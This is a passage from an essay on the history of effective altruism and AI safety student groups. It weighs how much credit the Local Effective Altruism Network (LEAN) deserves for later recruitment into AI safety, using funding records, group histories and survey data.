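Open Philanthropy paid for many of these clubs through a fellowship for university organisers. According to the Washington Post article, the fellowship could pay an undergraduate leader as much as $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance. A group could receive another $100,000 a year for expenses. At those maximum rates, one campus could cost more in a year than the $164,500 LEAN had sought for its worldwide work in 2018.

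Open Philanthropy had already passed its funding for EA groups to CEA. In July 2025, it handed most of its AI safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024. Open Philanthropy said that it still thought highly of student groups, but that organisers needed more active support than it could give. Kairos said at its launch that it had taken over a mentorship programme for organisers from CEA's groups team.

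*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) described the programme that would replace the old grants. Each group would get $500 to start with and more once its organisers had drawn up a budget with a mentor. Only some graduate students could receive a stipend for their time. Pathfinder was for AI safety and policy groups, and EA groups had to apply to CEA instead.

Kairos's published measures of its size count different things. In autumn 2025, it had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. Around the same time, it said it was helping the worldwide network of AI safety university groups grow from a few dozen to nearly 100, and that it had given out over $1.4 million. Kairos (2026) reported more than 100 organisers per semester, up from 15 at first, and a $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving to fund all its programmes for two years.

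Kairos also identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at what it considers core AI safety organisations after going through its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then checked each case. Kairos believes it was the main cause of a large fraction of these careers. It bases this on surveys it ran before and after its programmes, and on the fact that many of these people had dealt with no other AI safety programme. But the 80 include people from SPAR, a research programme whose applicants may already have been heading into the field, and Kairos did not compare participants with similar people who had not taken part.

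The route may also have become faster. In the 2020 survey, Rose estimated that people often took two to four years after first hearing of EA to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. Kairos now thinks its most promising participants start doing useful work in five to nine months. The estimates measure different things, and Kairos's leaves out most participants, but Kairos also says it has seen people move much faster than when it began.

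Chin and Rodskog found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities, and with money from Kairos they are now looking for students to start more. Like Ash in 2015, they ask for referrals and search online for likely contacts, but they expect more of the people they find. An introductory call is meant to test a student's motivation, knowledge and available time, and those who seem suitable get help finding co-founders and applying to Pathfinder.

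### Objections to recruiting students

Some objections come from people who have run these groups. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former organiser at Columbia who was leaving EA argued that university groups had poor standards of reasoning, that retreats could be manipulative, and that paying organisers might do harm. The author knew other groups only through conversations with their organisers. A related worry was that students were letting organisations such as 80,000 Hours decide which cause mattered most. One organiser replied that members did not have to agree with everything, and that their group had made its readings on AI careers optional because a full week on AI felt like too much.

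An AI safety group at least has its cause in its name, but its publicity can still understate its concerns. One organiser's guide from 2022 suggested leaving out "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" to seem more mainstream. In *AI safety university organizing*, an organiser recalled playing down catastrophic risks at first and letting the readings introduce them. A physics professor who had come to learn about reducing bias in her research found that the subject was much bigger than she expected. Starting with familiar topics is a normal way to teach, but it is harder to defend if the organisers' main aim is to recruit people to work on something else. Mukobi's email was more direct, telling students that failure could mean human extinction.

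Outside critics object to the focus on extinction. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's work on AI ethics, told the Washington Post that the conversation had been "hijacked". She and others argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms such as racist algorithms. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on threats to human survival, worried that students were learning from online forums that bypassed academic experts. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that present harms also deserve a strong response, but that both kinds of problem arise when AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. The foundation had focused on the more speculative risks partly because others were neglecting them.

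Groups might also make AI more dangerous by training people who then help companies build more powerful systems. The Harvard organisers acknowledged this risk from the start. The organiser who made the case for separate groups guessed that they produced about one unit of work on AI capabilities for every 20 on safety, but had little confidence in the number. One commenter thought the true ratio was worse, and another knew people who had wanted safety jobs but ended up in capabilities work.

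One common defence is that safety has far fewer people, so each new one matters more. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. If a programme adds 500 people to each, the ratio of capabilities to safety workers falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

That calculation assumes that a better ratio makes the world safer. A commenter on Kairos' post announcing its $50 million grant questioned this. They argued that if companies need a certain amount of safety work before they can build or sell stronger models, training more safety researchers could speed them up. An organiser of an AI safety university group replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome, encourages them to ask whether they should work at AI companies at all, and supports policy work as well as research. This did not satisfy the commenter, who wanted a robust programme to encourage people to leave jobs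 where they thought they were making things worse, and was not sure the field had a good record of doing this.

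## How much of the route into AI safety can be credited to LEAN?

LEAN had stopped working with groups before most of this recruiting began. It would still deserve some of the credit or blame if the groups it started in 2015 grew into ones that later sent people into AI safety. One way to check is to compare the places named in *Creating a local effective altruist presence* with places that have since had AI safety groups, and see how those groups began.

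### Places on the 2015 list

Prague, Atlanta, Ann Arbor, Waterloo and Central Virginia are all on Ash's list, and people in each have since organised work on AI safety. Some overlap was likely whatever LEAN did, because the list had 25 entries in the United States alone, many of them near large universities, where AI safety groups tend to start. The matches are evidence of LEAN's influence only if the later groups grew out of the earlier contacts.

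Prague has the most detailed history. According to CZEA's *Introducing Czech Association for Effective Altruism*, members of the local community around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, set up the association in the second half of 2016 with Radim Lacina from Oxford and Aleš Flídr from Harvard's EA group. The association grew from about five members to about fifteen after holding a conference. It then hosted two workshops taught by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that teaches reasoning skills. CZEA knew of at least seven participants who were working on AI safety or moving towards a career in reducing existential risk. Its later projects included a summer school and a research programme on AI safety.

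According to this history, a trip to a conference in Oxford turned the group's attention from giving to research, and meeting a CFAR instructor there led to the workshops. The history doesn't mention Ash's 2015 contact, who could have been one of the first five members, but the LessWrong community had its own reasons to meet. LEAN appears only in the comments, where someone promised to pass the post on to organisers who asked LEAN for help adapting EA to countries where English is not the main language, so by then LEAN was learning from Prague.

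The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative in Atlanta reported that more than 15 members had found paid fellowships or full-time roles in 2025–26. One of them started helping to run the group within about a week of having dinner with an organiser, and later became chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv thanked Open Philanthropy and their faculty advisers for supporting the group the year before. Neither review describes how the group began, but the dates make a link with LEAN unlikely. Georgia Tech's EA group was running AGI Safety Fundamentals within about a year of starting, and that course dates from 2021, so the EA group started about five years after Ash's list, or later.

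The other matches are weaker still:

- **Ann Arbor.** The Michigan AI Safety Initiative, or MAISI, gives its aims in a public directory but no founding history.
- **Waterloo.** A student founded the Waterloo AI Association in January 2026. WAIA (2026) reported 22 members after six months and said that its organisers had covered the costs themselves.
- **Central Virginia.** Chin, who now looks for students to start AI safety groups, founded one at the University of Virginia after first encountering EA in the summer of 2025. Chin also helped to revive the university's EA group, so there had been an earlier one, but does not mention who started it.

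Buenos Aires cannot count in LEAN's favour whatever happened there later, because Ash marked its contact as already in place.

None of these accounts names LEAN as a founder. This does not rule out a connection, since a student writing in 2026 might not know who set up a web page in 2015. But where the founders are known, they had other reasons to start a group.

### Volunteers who went into AI safety

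LEAN could also have influenced the people who worked on it. LEAN thanked Brian Tse, among others, when it introduced itself in November 2015. Tse later founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance. Sören Mindermann volunteered on .impact's EA newsletter and interviewed Ash about LEAN. He then took a PhD in machine learning at Oxford and became scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, according to *Sören MINDERMANN* (2025), a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI.

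There is little reason to think that LEAN caused either career. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025) mentions that Tse worked in investment banking at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI safety, and GovAI's *Brian Tse* lists studies at Harvard, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong. Neither profile mentions LEAN. People who volunteer for an EA project are usually committed already, and they have often read the same books and met the same people as others who go into AI safety.

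Such examples are also easy to find by starting with people now prominent in AI safety and searching old announcements for their names. A fairer test would follow everyone who volunteered, including those who went into other work, and compare them with similar EAs who did not volunteer. Wildeford, a co-founder of .impact, still felt unqualified to recommend AI projects in 2017, so working on .impact did not reliably turn people into AI specialists.

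Volunteering could still have helped. Some respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had benefited from running a group, and running a network of groups might teach similar skills. But neither Tse nor Mindermann has said in a published account that volunteering helped them in this way.

### A ceiling from the 2020 survey

The same survey gives a rough upper limit on what LEAN's seeding contributed. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard earned 53% of the weighted impact points that went to groups. If LEAN started none of them, the groups it did start earned at most the other 47%. Without the weights, the limit is 56%.

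LEAN very probably did not start the main groups at these four universities. None is on Ash's list, although one entry, "Bay Area", covers the region around Stanford. Open Philanthropy described the main groups at all four as much older than some counterparts that had started in 2016 or later. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* quotes a 2014 blog post by a co-president of Harvard's undergraduate group, so the group was active before LEAN's recruitment drive. The 53% also includes three other Harvard groups, for which Open Philanthropy gave no founding dates. If LEAN had started one of those, the ceiling would be somewhat higher.

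The true figure is probably far below 47%. Subtracting the survey's published shares from one another divides that 47% into 8% for groups at other top-ranked universities, 15% for groups at all remaining universities, and 24% for groups outside universities. Some of the 47% belongs to groups that were also older than LEAN. Respondents mentioned EA London (started in 2013) and Yale's group (started in 2014).

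The ten highest-scoring groups earned 73% of the weighted points. If LEAN started none of those ten, it can be credited with at most 27% of the points. Open Philanthropy withheld some of the groups' names to protect respondents, so outsiders cannot check whether LEAN started any of the ten.

These are also shares of a fairly small part of the total. Even if groups account for all of the 10–20% that the survey attributed to groups and online forums together, 47% of that is at most about 9% of the total.

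The ceiling applies only to LEAN's seeding of new groups, not to its support for existing ones. LEAN offered its newsletter, calls and technical help to any EA group, so it could have helped an organiser at Stanford or Oxford. The survey was poorly suited to detecting such help, because a student would naturally credit the group and not whoever paid for its website. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure, partly because it worried that low scores would make organisations look worse than the evidence justified. Its open questions revealed no widely shared influence missing from its list, but respondents could easily have failed to mention an organisation that worked behind the scenes.

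The ceiling also applies only to the people Open Philanthropy surveyed in 2020, not all of whom worked on AI safety. Nor do the points measure counterfactual impact. Even if a group that LEAN seeded had scored well, someone else might have started it a year later, and its organisers would have done most of the work. In 2015, Ash similarly thanked local groups for doing "the lion's share of outreach work".

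### Who started the university groups?

University groups earned 76% of the weighted points, and LEAN was not the main organisation trying to start them. Under *Local EA Groups*, the plan LEAN shared with CEA and EAF in early 2016, Giving What We Can would list priority universities, find EAs who could help it reach students there, and have its whole team send the first emails. In March it aimed to help build interest in new groups at ten universities, and it planned to give every new group a mentor.

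LEAN's part of the plan was less specific. It would do a "bit more seeding" in March and a "fair bit more" in May, and contact people from the EA Survey who lived in regions without a group. The plan did not call for LEAN to concentrate on universities, although LEAN had not avoided them altogether. Ash's list included Brown, Cornell, Oberlin College and the University of Idaho.

Later in 2016, LEAN chose to focus its growth efforts on medium-sized city groups, which had four to ten committed organisers and could attract more than 80 people to an event. LEAN thought university groups had an easier job because their universities already provided much of what they needed. It therefore considered help for a city group slightly less likely to work, but more likely to achieve something that would not have happened anyway.

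This was a sensible way to look for counterfactual impact, and LEAN wanted to grow EA as a whole, not AI safety in particular. But groups outside universities received only 24% of the weighted points in the 2020 survey. If LEAN was right about city groups, it made a bigger difference to groups that turned out to matter less for the route into AI safety.

The largest expansion of university groups came after LEAN had closed. According to *Growth and engagement in EA groups*, the number of active university groups grew by 30% in 2021 and by another 62% in 2022. CEA based these rates on groups that were still active in December 2022, so they overstate growth but still show when the surviving groups started. Together, the two increases multiply the total by about 2.1, which means just over half of the university groups active at the end of 2022 had started in the previous two years, too late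 for LEAN to have seeded them.

CEA gave new groups more intensive help than LEAN had been able to afford. In the autumn 2022 round of CEA's accelerator, 112 organisers received mentoring and 104 of them also received a stipend. LEAN's mentoring programme had reached nine pairs. CEA also concentrated on 17 groups at a small set of universities. CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400% in the past year* reported that 13 of these groups had funding for an organiser in 2021–22, up from six the year before. CEA attributed part of the increase to another team's encouragement to apply for funding.

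EA Netherlands and Stanford's EA group also helped start university groups, and several new organisers had first taken an online EA programme. *AI safety university organizing* explains that many of the AI safety student groups then split off from EA university groups. Most of what we know about their origins therefore points to CEA, Open Philanthropy and a few well-established student groups.

### The case for indirect credit

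LEAN may have mattered more through work that others later used than through the groups it seeded. Ash recalled that relatively few people were working with local groups when LEAN began. LEAN spent the next four years making groups easier to find, collecting advice on how to run them, and asking organisers what they needed. Most of the influences in the 2020 survey date from roughly the same years. If LEAN's help kept even two or three very productive groups going, or persuaded larger organisations to invest in groups sooner, that could have mattered more than its seeding.

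The public directory long outlasted LEAN's work with groups. In January 2022, as university groups were multiplying, the EA Hub still held the list of all EA groups. A student could have found a nearby group through this service, which LEAN had built, but there are no published figures for how many did.

LEAN's guides also reached later organisers. When Tan and McCurdy moved them to CEA's site, they condensed and updated some pages and redirected the old links. Someone starting a group in 2022 could have used advice that LEAN had gathered, although LEAN had built the original site partly from other people's material. CEA updated every page in October 2023 after interviewing more than forty users, so probably little of the original text remains. CEA also had its own materials and would probably have produced something similar without LEAN, perhaps a few years later.

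The surveys may have influenced funders. LEAN's 2017 survey and interviews showed that organisers wanted personal advice and money. CEA was offering more of both by early 2019, and LEAN welcomed this in *Local Effective Altruism Network's New Focus for 2019* as something it had long argued for. But LEAN did not say its survey had prompted the grants. CEA had also helped to write the survey and had other ways of learning what groups needed.

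It is harder to judge whether LEAN kept groups going until funders arrived. A website and mailbox that passed to the next organiser could have saved some groups that depended on one person. But probably more than half the entries in LEAN's 2016 database were not active groups by 2020, and many of the university groups that CEA later helped did not exist while LEAN was operating.

The Netherlands might be a good place to look for a longer chain of influence. Amsterdam was one of the new presences on Ash's 2015 list. By 2022 EA Netherlands was seeding university groups, and CEA's census included eight Dutch groups founded that year, more than in any other country except the United States. If Ash's contact in Amsterdam helped to bring the first Dutch EAs together, LEAN deserves some credit for those later groups. The census does not cover how EA Netherlands began. Someone who was there in 2015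 might be able to settle the question in a short comment, as cafelow did for Christchurch.
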